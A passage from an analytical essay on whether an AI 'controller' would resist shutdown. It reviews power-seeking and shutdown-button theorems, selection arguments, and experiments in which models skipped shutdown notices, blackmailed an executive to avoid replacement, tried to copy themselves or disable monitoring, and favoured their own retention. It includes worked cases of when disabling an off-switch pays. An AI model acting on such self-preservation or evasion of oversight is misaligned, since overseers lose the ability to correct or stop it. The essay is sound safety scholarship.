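Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, both places in the left room at 2 and both places in the right room at 1, so it will shut down. Most shuffles of its values would make it stay on, but this matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. He gives himself as another example. When he sees an old lady at a crossing, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her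 at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles of his values that favour crime, but it barely raises the chance that he would have turned out to be a criminal.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that some shuffles are likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore about how closely training an advanced agent resembles guessing. Their model cannot answer that question because it does not include training.

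Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is far less than disempowering humanity, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense. This objection identifies a serious gap in an argument that ordinary AI systems will take over the world. The gap matters less for a controller, because its builders have already given it power and only need to know whether they can take it back.

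### What random desires predict

Gallow studied an agent with random desires and found that such desires make some kinds of choice more likely than others, without settling what any particular agent will do. Thorstad reports that Gallow found a bias towards choices that keep options open. However, removing humans from power might close options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Favouring choices that keep options open also differs from maximising the chance that they stay open, which is what an agent would be doing if it fortified itself against every conceivable threat.

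Gallow warns, too, that some definitions of power make the thesis empty. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, then it is useful by definition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies with a partial defence that does not tie power to the ends the agent happens to have. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If L(*x*) is the set available in position *x*, then position *x* gives at least as much power as position *y* when

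L(*y*) ⊆ L(*x*),

which means that the agent can do everything in *x* that it could do in *y*. Tarsney then considers an agent with random values. The distribution of these values favours no outcome in advance and excludes no pattern of preferences except complete indifference. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose *x* if the set there is strictly larger. If *x* extends the set in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

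Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available to it, the one that follows from doing nothing. A surviving agent can still do nothing, but it can also do many other things. The argument does not rely on shuffling or on the number of states, so Dreamland does not undermine it. It does rely on what Tarsney calls a modicum of idealisation, the assumption that being idle leads to the same future as being off. This assumption is doubtful for a controller, because people who switch one off will usually install a successor, and a controller that stays on prevents that even if it does nothing. It could still reach much the same future by stepping down later, but not if its refusal to be switched off has already started a war with its overseers.

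Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can both cover every choice and predict what agents with unknown goals will do. A case with four possible outcomes shows why. In position X, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with all but one of the outcomes should choose X, where its chance of an acceptable result is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four should choose Y, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Nobody can tell which position an agent is more likely to choose without knowing how hard it is to please.

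### Goals that fit the training

Developers do not pick an agent's goals at random, so a theorem about all possible goals may have little to do with trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to address this by considering only goals that fit the training, meaning goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best available. More than one goal usually qualifies. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

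Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent that can shut down or carry on in a new situation, where it can reach only states it never visited in training. Its learned goal could therefore assign any rewards to these states and still be compatible with the training. Krakovna and Kramar then swap rewards between states, much as Turner and colleagues do. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent can wait indefinitely in a new state that gives a reward of 2 per step, for a discounted total of 20. If its learned goal gives a single reward of 30 for shutting down, the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well, but under that goal shutting down is worth 2 and waiting is worth 300, so the agent stays on.

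The same swap works for any state that the agent can return to often enough for its expected discounted number of visits to exceed 1. If there are *n* such states, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that do not, so the share of goals under which the agent avoids shutdown is at least

*n*/(*n* + 1).

The figure is 90 per cent with nine such states and 99 per cent with 99. A more patient agent gives more weight to later visits, so more states qualify.

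The stated assumptions are that the agent learns a goal at all, that it is patient, and that no reward is negative. The last condition matters because an agent that loses something on every step has a reason to stop. The agent also receives the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it receives that reward forever. A one-time reward suits an agent that doesn't care what happens after it stops. A controller would probably have goals about the state of the world, which would still matter by those goals after the controller is off.

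Thorstad concentrates on the assumption that all the goals that fit the training are equally likely, which in effect means that training has no influence on behaviour in states the agent has not visited. He gives the example of finding someone's pet albino snake unattended. You have probably never been in this situation, but you have learned enough about theft and other people's property to walk away, almost regardless of how many other things you could do with the snake. He argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

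This objection is strong because the result depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose there are 99 states to swap with, and each goal that favours shutdown is *w* times as likely as each of its counterparts. The agent then accepts shutdown with probability *w*/(*w* + 99). If *w* is 1, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, the probability is 1 per cent. If training has made such goals 1,000 times as likely as their counterparts, it is 91 per cent. The theorem does not provide a way to estimate *w*, which anyone assessing a real system would want to know.

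A controller is nevertheless a harder case for Thorstad than the snake. He agrees that training with more shutdown requests would be sensible, but the controller's builders cannot train it to obey them while it actually governs the world. They would have to rely on simulations, and an agent that could tell a simulation from the real thing might learn to behave well only in the simulation. Whether its obedience would carry over is an empirical question, and anyone who adopts the equal-likelihood assumption is simply assuming that it would not.

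### Thornley's button

Thornley's theorem needs no assumption about how common different goals are. He considers an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent does nothing, the probability that someone presses the button is, say, 50 per cent. The agent could lower that to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent.

As Thorstad sets them out, the theorem has six conditions:

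- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting something it prefers.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step and working backwards from there.
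- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects to happen with one. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to get the button pressed.

Suppose the agent values its future at 60 if the button stays unpressed and at 59 if someone presses it. Leaving the button alone is worth 59.5 on average, preventing the pressing 59.9 and causing it 59.1. The difference between being on and being off is tiny, but it decides the matter because nothing stands against it. In the terms of the earlier resistance condition, interference has a *k* of zero, so the agent interferes whenever

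(*g* − *f*)(V_on − V_off) > 0,

where *g* is the probability of a pressing if it leaves the button alone and *f* is the lower probability if it interferes. The theorem itself does not need these numbers, since the agent's ranking of the two futures is enough.

In practice, an agent usually has to give something up to interfere with its shutdown button. According to *The Law of Stop*, Thornley's two further theorems, together with the first, show that agents meeting modest-looking conditions will often manipulate the button even then, and that features that make an agent useful can strengthen the incentive. A patient agent, for example, will give up more now to protect what it could achieve later, and an agent that ranks its options finely will seldom be indifferent between being on and being off. As a remedy, Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter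 periods of operation, which is meant to remove the preference from which the theorem starts.

### When a request to stop is evidence

Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He adds an earlier step in which a human may ask for shutdown, and argues that the request changes two things. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes prefers, like Thorstad's dog, to comply once someone has asked. Interfering after a request therefore matters to it in itself, so it no longer satisfies the sixth condition.

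The request also gives the agent evidence that it may be mistaken, as it did for the self-doubting agent earlier. This reply is compatible with all six conditions of Thornley's theorem. If the request persuades the agent that being off would be better by its own standards, the theorem implies that the agent will help get the button pressed.

How much a shutdown request should change the agent's estimate of the risk of disaster depends on who makes it. Suppose the agent values normal operation at 100, a disaster at −10,000 and being off at 60, and initially puts the chance that carrying on leads to disaster at one in a thousand. Carrying on then has an expected value of 89.9. The table compares careful overseers with nervous ones, and assumes that a request always leads to shutdown if the agent doesn't interfere with the button.

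| | Careful overseers | Nervous overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a request if disaster is coming | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a request otherwise | 1% | 25% |
| Value of carrying on after a request | −381 | 80 |
| Value of leaving the button alone from the start | 94.5 | 84.9 |
| Value of disabling the button from the start | 89.9 | 89.9 |

If its overseers are careful, the agent should stop when asked and leave the button working beforehand, because the benefit of the warning outweighs the loss from an occasional needless shutdown. This partly answers the worry that an obedient agent would still try to prevent the order. If its overseers are nervous, a request to stop raises the estimated risk of disaster only to about two in a thousand, so carrying on is still better than stopping, and the agent has a reason to disable the button in advance. A controller that believed it understood the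 world much better than its overseers might well judge them to be nervous.

A misaligned controller that regards the disaster as a success would not take a shutdown request as a warning. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the theorem could argue this, but says they would have to show that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. He thinks this claim is much stronger than the claim that perfect alignment is difficult, and gives the example of his dog, which will not eat him even though it sometimes disobeys him.

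Thornley has argued that it would be hard to directly train an agent to be averse to manipulating its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that such training is necessary only if the agent is otherwise inclined to resist requests, which is the point in dispute. This reply puts the burden of proof on those who expect resistance, which is reasonable for most purposes. But the builders of a machine with authority over everyone deserve less benefit of the doubt, because people might not find out that it was indifferent to their wishes until it ignored them.

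### From most possible agents to one controller

Counting theorems are most useful to someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, but the builders of a controller would know a good deal about them. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident that the machine has the attitude to shutdown they intended. The counting results are relevant only to the remaining 10 per cent, where the machine has goals that nobody chose. If those goals were effectively random and three-quarters of them favoured staying on, the overall probability that the controller resists shutdown would be 7.5 per cent. If 99 per cent favoured staying on, it would be 9.9 per cent. The builders' error rate makes much more difference. Cutting it from one in ten to one in 10,000 would make that probability about a thousand times smaller, whichever theorem one used.

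The theorems therefore mainly give a reason not to assume that mistakes will be harmless. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he allows that their goals may turn out to be predictably benign. But he considers the exact probabilities somewhat beside the point, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He also expects his results to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power is attractive under almost any values. A controller is the clearest example of such an agent.

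Thornley's theorem applies to a single controller. If the machine meets the six conditions and expects to do better by its own standards while it is running, it will try to keep people from pressing the button, however carefully its builders chose its goals. To prevent this, the builders would have to make it violate at least one of the conditions, or make it prefer to be off whenever people have good reason to switch it off. They would then have to check that the machine they built meets one of these requirements, which they could not do by proving a theorem.

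## Whether a controller without rivals would still protect itself

When Goertzel proposed the AI Nanny, he decided that Omohundro's argument did not apply to it. He called the argument "mainly evolutionary" and took it to concern an AI competing for survival with systems of roughly equal intelligence and power. Goertzel thought the AI Nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody got past its defences and built one, or it met alien minds. If he is right, supremacy makes an agent safer, and a controller, unlike other powerful machines, need not acquire a self-preservation drive.

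### What Omohundro's argument assumes

Omohundro discusses rivals mainly in an argument about rationality. In his 2008 talk, he observed that traders will exploit an agent with circular preferences, much as competing species exploit one another's weaknesses. He argued that markets and evolution correct only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time, whereas a self-improving AI would examine its own design for every weakness it might have. He expected such an AI to become rational even without competitors.

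He argues for self-protection later in the talk, without mentioning rivals. In the 2013 version, the threat to the chess robot is a roboticist who reassures nervous onlookers by saying, "We can always unplug it!" The roboticist is a threat because he can reach the plug, even though he is not the robot's equal and is not competing with it for anything.

Goertzel did not always read the argument so narrowly. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, summarise Omohundro as arguing that any advanced AI system will very likely show the drives, and they don't mention competition. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, objected instead that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treat the dangers of machines that maximise a reward as dangers of AI in general. This is a better objection, because it disputes whether an advanced AI must have the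 kind of goal that the argument assumes. But it does little to defend the AI Nanny, which has explicit goals by design.

In answering Omohundro, Goertzel says that the AI Nanny's goals would include keeping itself smarter and more powerful than any human for 200 years. Switching it off in year 50 would defeat that goal. His reply relies on programmers installing a self-preservation drive, even though he rejects the idea that one might arise as a by-product.

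Goertzel also asks what could make the machine selfish, and observes that "power corrupts" is a claim about human psychology. That is a fair answer to the fear that the machine's goals will change once it is in power. But Omohundro's argument does not depend on such a change, because a machine that kept its original goals could still have a reason to resist shutdown.

Some of the other behaviour that Omohundro predicts does depend on competitors. He expects systems to acquire resources early, partly to keep others from using them. He also credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent in a conflict might give itself a new desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would badly harm the agent itself, and then reveal that desire in order to deter attackers. An agent without rivals would have less use for either tactic, so a controller might well be less grasping and less vengeful than one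 power among many, though it would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

### How supremacy changes the incentive

Having no rivals affects every term of the resistance condition, (*p* − *q*)(V_on − V_off) > *k*, where *p* − *q* is how much resisting reduces the chance of shutdown, V_on − V_off is how much the agent would lose if it were shut down, and *k* is what the agent gives up by resisting.

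Having no rivals usually gives an agent more to lose from being shut down. If a hospital group switches off one firm's diagnostic AI, another firm's product can take over, so little may be lost by the first system's standards. But nothing else could do a controller's job of restraining every military power at once, so unless a successor is ready, shutting it down would undo most of what it was working for. The difference is smaller if an agent's rivals are hostile. An agent at war may expect the victor to turn its resources against everything the agent values, in which case the agent has as much to lose as a controller.

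Supremacy also tends to make resistance easier. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in an essay on when an AI would have reason to gain or keep power in ways its makers did not intend. He asks how much the agent wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad it would consider failure, and how satisfied it would be if it behaved itself. His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has several reasons to keep her job instead, because she would have to lie and steal, she has an even chance of failing, and if she succeeded she would have to live abroad under a false name.

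An AI that could take over the world easily, and in many ways, would have fewer reasons not to. Failure would be too unlikely to worry about, and if the AI disliked one method, it could probably find another that it did not mind. Carlsmith concludes that seeing some advantage in having the power would be enough to make it try. A controller's builders put it in this position from the start, and the defences they gave it against usurpers would also work against the engineers.

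However, being able to switch methods overcomes only objections to particular methods. A controller that objected to ruling against people's wishes in itself would object to every method of doing so, and *k* would stay high. Goertzel's inhibition against actions that a strong majority would oppose might have this effect if most of the world wanted the machine off. It would have less effect if only a few engineers wanted the machine off because they had found a fault that nobody else understood.

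The chance of being shut down works in the opposite direction. A controller that nobody can switch off gains nothing from further precautions, and it may tolerate critics whom a weaker machine would try to silence. This is the best case for Goertzel's view. But the controller's defences keep the chance of shutdown low, so it still has a reason to maintain them. The table shows the difference with invented figures. V_on is 100 throughout, and *k* is higher for the agent that has equals because they would be alarmed if it fortified itself.

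| Decision | Chance of shutdown without the measure | Chance with it | V_off | Gain | *k* | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several equals fortifies itself | 20% | 10% | 60 | 4 | 6 | No |
| A new controller removes a manual off-switch | 10% | 0 | 20 | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| An established controller adds one more defence | 0.1% | 0 | 20 | 0.08 | 1 | No |
| An established controller maintains its existing defences | 10% | 0.1% | 20 | 7.9 | 1 | Yes |
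| An established controller ignores an order to stop | 100% | 0 | 20 | 80 | 1 | Yes |

The low chance of shutdown is decisive only when the controller is already secure and is considering an extra precaution. When it is ordered to stop, or must decide whether to let its defences lapse, the size of the loss and the ease of resisting matter more. So a controller that turned down extra precautions for years might still have an interest in its own survival.

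A ready successor with the same goals would again remove most of the controller's incentive to protect itself, but people who want to correct the controller will not offer it such a successor.

Having no rivals also changes whom the agent protects itself against. A company's AI that guards against sabotage by competitors is doing what the company wants. Without competitors, every threat to the controller comes from the people it governs, apart from accidents and the aliens Goertzel mentions. Omohundro thinks paying a very poor system to change its goals might work, but those people couldn't pay this controller to do so because it would already command the world's resources.

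### Selection among competing systems

Goertzel's word "evolutionary" suits a different argument, which does depend on competition. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI agents that deceive people, gain power and preserve themselves. He relies on three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

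- individuals differ from one another;
- later versions resemble earlier ones;
- some variants spread faster than others.

None of these requires genes. AI agents could differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new systems on old ones, and users copy the systems that serve them best. An agent doesn't have to want to survive for selection to favour it. Hendrycks imagines companies that loosen an instruction from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law" and so outperform more scrupulous competitors. He also expects some agents to persuade their overseers that an off-switch is a needless liability, or to become so embedded in power grids and financial systems that they are hard to remove.

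Small differences in survival can compound quickly. Suppose that 1 per cent of a large population of agents tends to obstruct shutdown, that 99 per cent of these agents stay in use each round, compared with 90 per cent of the rest, and that developers replace the lost agents by copying survivors at random. The ratio of obstructive agents to others then grows by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, each round. Obstructive agents are a majority after 49 rounds and more than 99 per cent of the population after 100, even though no agent has changed its behaviour and no developer wanted this result.

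Hendrycks bases his claim on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population. In its standard form it is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E[*w* Δ*z*].

Here *z* is the strength of the trait in an individual, in this case the tendency to obstruct shutdown, and *w* is the number of successors it leaves. A bar marks a population average, and Δ marks a change from one round to the next. The covariance term, Cov(*w*, *z*), represents selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term covers changes between an individual and its own successors, for instance through retraining.

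If the population is a single controller, nothing varies, so the covariance is zero and selection cannot produce a drive for self-preservation. The controller could still acquire the drive through training or by changing its own design.

Hendrycks himself acknowledges that his argument requires more than one AI agent, and that unprecedented global coordination could end the competition and thwart natural selection. He also imagines a single well-intentioned laboratory whose system dominates the market, so that its researchers determine what AI agents are like, but he considers this highly improbable. Bostrom counts control over evolution among the advantages of a singleton, because it could deliberately change which traits succeed. On this argument, self-preservation is more likely to develop among many competing agents than in a single agent.

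How much selection raises the likelihood of self-preservation depends on who does the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI development resembles the domestication of animals more than evolution in the wild, because designers choose which systems to copy and tend to choose obedient and friendly ones. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that escape human control and reproduce by themselves. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives more weight to the danger of selection than to instrumental convergence, because selection is a proven source of selfish creatures and works as well on machines as on living things.

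Domestication works only on traits the breeder can see. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread by being useful or by merely appearing useful. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's observation that human societies have punished aggressive people for thousands of generations without eliminating the tendency, because such people behave well when they might be caught. Developers who discard every system that openly resists shutdown might likewise keep some that resist only when nobody is watching. This weakens the reply, although it doesn't show that developers would miss many such systems.

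A controller with no rivals once in power may still have been shaped by selection, because it might have won a race between companies or states. Under the Price equation, a trait does not disappear just because the race ends. If earlier rounds of competition favoured systems that were hard to switch off, the winner would probably be one of them.

Competition could also continue inside the controller. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity. Hendrycks warns that an AI which delegates work to other AIs may come to resemble a large company, in which each department has an incentive to preserve itself and make the rest of the company depend on it. He compares the delegates to gut bacteria, which help their host digest food but multiply out of control when antibiotics kill their competitors. A controller with no wish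 to survive might therefore still contain components that made it difficult to turn off.

### Self-preservation without selection

Boudry's Human Progress essay, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, revives Goertzel's objection in a stronger form. He argues that people expect machines to try to preserve themselves because, until recently, every goal-directed agent they knew was a product of natural selection. No chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate. Boudry would expect a self-preservation drive to emerge in Robotic Park, an imaginary factory described by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, where millions of robots fight for control and the winners reproduce. Without such competition, he sees no reason why a machine should have the persistent, overarching goals that make survival useful.

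The chess engine is weak evidence because it cannot foresee being switched off, as a controller could. Boudry argues more convincingly that designers can make goals conditional and limited in time, by telling a system to pursue a task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. The instruction would need careful wording, because an agent that counts only what it achieves while running will achieve more by running longer. The first condition could therefore create the incentive to keep running that the second is meant to remove.

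Quillette's essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) objects that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are connected. That doubt is reasonable for AI in general, but a particular controller could have lasting goals even without rivals, depending on how its builders design it. Goertzel's design would have such goals because it includes a 200-year mandate.

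### Whether a controller must be one agent

So far the controller has been a maximiser, a single goal-directed agent that protects itself so that something will keep pursuing its goals. Other mechanisms could do at least part of the same job, and it is not always obvious what in them would preserve itself.

The controller could be an enforcer that follows fixed rules. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that its subjects would hardly notice in daily life, because it would only maintain certain background conditions, such as general security. Suppose the enforcer's rule is to disable any nuclear weapon that its sensors detect. It acts on present facts and has no goal about the future, so the first premise of the instrumental argument fails. But an attacker could disable its sensors and then build the weapon undisturbed. Its designers could fix this by telling it to ensure that nobody ever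 builds one, but that would give it a goal about the future and therefore a reason to stay in operation.

The builders could instead add a separate rule that the enforcer must protect its equipment. Boudry rejects the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must protect its own existence, arguing that nobody should program such a drive into an AI. An enforcer with that rule would defend itself without calculating that survival was useful, and would keep doing so after the original danger had passed. A narrower rule might exempt shutdown by authorised people, but the enforcer would then have to recognise who was authorised.

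The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a more thorough division of labour in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that developers could provide superhuman abilities through many separate services, each with a bounded task, without building one agent with its own goals. In arms control, one service might scan shipments for weapon parts, another might estimate what a suspicious laboratory could produce, and officials would decide whether to send inspectors. The scanning service's task ends with each report, so continuing to exist afterwards would not help it complete that task.

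Carlsmith accepts that dividing useful work among modular AI services might make AI safer. Searching code for hidden weaknesses, or judging whether an action looks suspicious, does not seem to need especially long-term planning. But he adds that his analysis still applies if the services together make up an agent. That depends on whether something chooses among plans by their long-term results and directs the services accordingly. If officials do this, the services are their tools and there is no artificial controller. If the officials are too slow and hand the decisions to a planning service, that service becomes the controller and can use the others to defend itself.

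A collection of services might be hard to shut down even without a central planner, because its operators would want to keep their jobs and hospitals or ports might come to depend on its forecasts. Its parts could also work against one another. Hendrycks gives the example of the United States in 2010, when the Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration urged them to eat less saturated fat. A collection this divided would be unlikely to organise its own defence, but it might also be unable to stop an arms race.

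An institution with elected heads, such as Bostrom's world republic, can outlast whoever runs it. A president who loses an election may want to stay, while the courts and the civil service have good reason to want the institution to continue under the winner. The institution might therefore help to remove its head, even if it would resist its own abolition. A maximiser has no such division between the institution and its head. Builders could try to copy the institution by giving an AI a fixed term of office, but this would work only if something other than that AI controlled the succession.

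These alternatives may also differ in how long they last. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. A controller that had these technologies but did not use them might soon lose its position to somebody who wanted it more. Suppose half of the controllers people might build would defend their position, and 90 per cent of these would still be in power after a century, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Nine out of ten of the surviving controllers would then be self-protecting, compared with half at the start.

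This is a fact about which controllers survive, and it doesn't make a new controller more likely to have a drive to protect itself. But builders who want a long-lived controller still need some way to defend it. They could give that job to human guards, who would keep usurpers away from the machine but switch it off on a lawful order. Whoever gave the guards their orders would then hold the highest authority.

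## What experiments on present AI systems show

Researchers have tested whether existing language models resist shutdown, though nobody can test a central controller until one is built. Most of these experiments use agents, which here means language models that can run commands, read files or send emails to complete a task. Some of the agents have disabled shutdown scripts, threatened people or falsified records. Such behaviour has at least four possible explanations, which imply different ways to stop it.

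| Explanation | What should end the resistance |
|---|---|
| The agent wants to finish its task | The task is complete, or a successor will complete it |
| The agent misreads its instructions | A clear statement that shutdown takes priority |
| The agent imitates stories and human behaviour | A plain description without drama |
| The agent has a stable drive to survive for its own sake | None of these |

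The explanations can overlap. A clear instruction that stopping takes priority over the task should also stop an agent that is only trying to finish the task.

### The maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

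An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if this interrupted its work, but fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. The figures for Grok 4 are somewhat uncertain, because *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, a review by Chin (2026), reports a rate of about 90 per cent for that model under strengthened instructions.

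Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, ran a similar test with clearer instructions. Thorstad reports that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to shut down. They also complied when they learned that their operators would wipe them and that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad takes this as a sign that models respond to reasons. The prospect of permanent deletion also makes this a severe test, because an agent that valued survival should resist deletion most. Chin notes that Schlatter's group, Palisade Research, saw more resistance when models learned that nobody would ever run them again. Both results could be right if models weakly prefer to stay on but clear instructions override that preference.

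Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried sending the shutdown order after the models had handed in their answers. All three complied every time, as would be expected if they had resisted only to finish the work. Misreading played a part too, since the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often raised the possibility that getting past the notice was the real puzzle. With the clearer instructions, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is unlikely to be above about 3/*n*, so Gemini's rate in that setup was probably below 0.3 per cent.

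Thorstad also notes that resisting shutdown in the maths test harmed nobody, that the test is a single study of a single task, and that most of the resistance that persisted after an instruction to comply came from one of the thirteen models. He concludes that the results are far from showing that agents would resist shutdown when their actions were leading to catastrophe. He is right, but if models resist because they want to finish their task, that is less reassuring in a controller, whose task has no end. People would have to rely on the controller to put shutdown ahead of its work. In these tests a sentence or two was usually enough to make models do this, but the maths task came from the same set of instructions. A controller's goals might come largely from training, and a sentence might not override them.

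According to Chin, Palisade's researchers suggest that developers who reward models mainly for correct answers in maths and programming may teach them to work around obstacles, including shutdown notices. This would explain why models that were strong problem-solvers resisted shutdown most, even if they did not value their own operation.

### The fictional company

Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers in a simulated company. Each model had an ordinary business task and access to the company's emails. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that day and that he was having an affair. According to Chin, several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. Instructing the models not to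 blackmail anyone reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

In another version, the models had no particular goal, and they read in the emails that their replacement had the same priorities as they did. Most still resorted to blackmail. If they had wanted only to see a goal achieved, a successor with the same priorities should have removed most of their reason to resist. Some models doubted that the successor shared their priorities, which is consistent with the instrumental argument. Others asserted that self-preservation mattered, which is some of the better evidence for a drive, but a model could also have learned to say so from fiction.

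Other experiments suggest that a stated goal matters. When Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that its developers planned to replace it, it tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of tests. It tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent. Chin reports that the second figure fell below 1 per cent without the strong wording. *SchemeArena* (2026) varied goals and pressure separately to see which led agents to scheme, that is, to pursue an objective covertly. Adding an explicit long-term goal produced scheming rates of 74 to 81 per cent in four models, and pressure had much less effect. These rates cover all scheming, not only attempts to avoid shutdown.

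Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). They attributed earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself fell almost to zero. This result is hard to reconcile with the blackmail by models that had no particular goal, unless newer models behave differently or something else in that scenario provoked it.

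The DeepMind team added that businesses almost never stress a goal this way in their prompts. The builders of a central controller probably would, so tests that stress a goal are closer to the situation of a machine like Goertzel's AI Nanny than ordinary office use is.

Developers can reduce the behaviour. In a study from May 2026 that Chin summarises, Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. More recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. The drop fits the view that models partly copy what they have read, although the safety principles may have caused some of it.

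Chin argues that the underlying motive persists in other forms, citing four other kinds of misconduct from Anthropic's tests, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. This doesn't follow, because a model that helps somebody commit fraud is not obviously protecting itself or its goals. A better reason for doubt is that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the scene as real in its reasoning, so a rate near zero in a familiar test may partly measure how easily a model recognises the test.

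### Models that judge their own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in a model's advice, whereas the experiments so far let a model act against its shutdown. They gave 23 models the same 1,000 decisions about whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model made every decision twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model recommended keeping the system in use when it played that system, but installing the replacement when it played the replacement.

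Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. The highest was 77.7 per cent, for a version of Grok 4, and the lowest was 3.5 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When biased models played the old system, they cited switching costs that the scenario did not mention, but they dismissed the same costs when they played the candidate. The effect was largest when the new system was better by less than two percentage points, which made either choice easy to defend.

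Chance does not explain these rates. A model that tossed a coin for each decision would score 25 per cent, but it would also vote against its own role both times in 25 per cent of cases, and Migliarini and colleagues found that this almost never happened. Advocacy is a more serious rival explanation. A model that argued for whichever side it was playing, as a barrister does, would score 100 per cent without caring about its survival, which is not at stake when it plays the candidate.

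One Qwen model showed the bias at a rate of 76.6 per cent in the version that answers directly and 33.2 per cent in the version that reasons at length first. This also suggests that the bias is a habit that reasoning partly corrects. If the models had worked out that survival served their goals, more reasoning should have strengthened the bias or left it unchanged. Describing the successor as a continuation of the model also reduced the bias, and describing the two as competitors increased it.

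The results for one release do not hold for the next. The chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20.3 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 per cent, so the builders of a controller could not rely on tests of its predecessor.

### Dismissal and death

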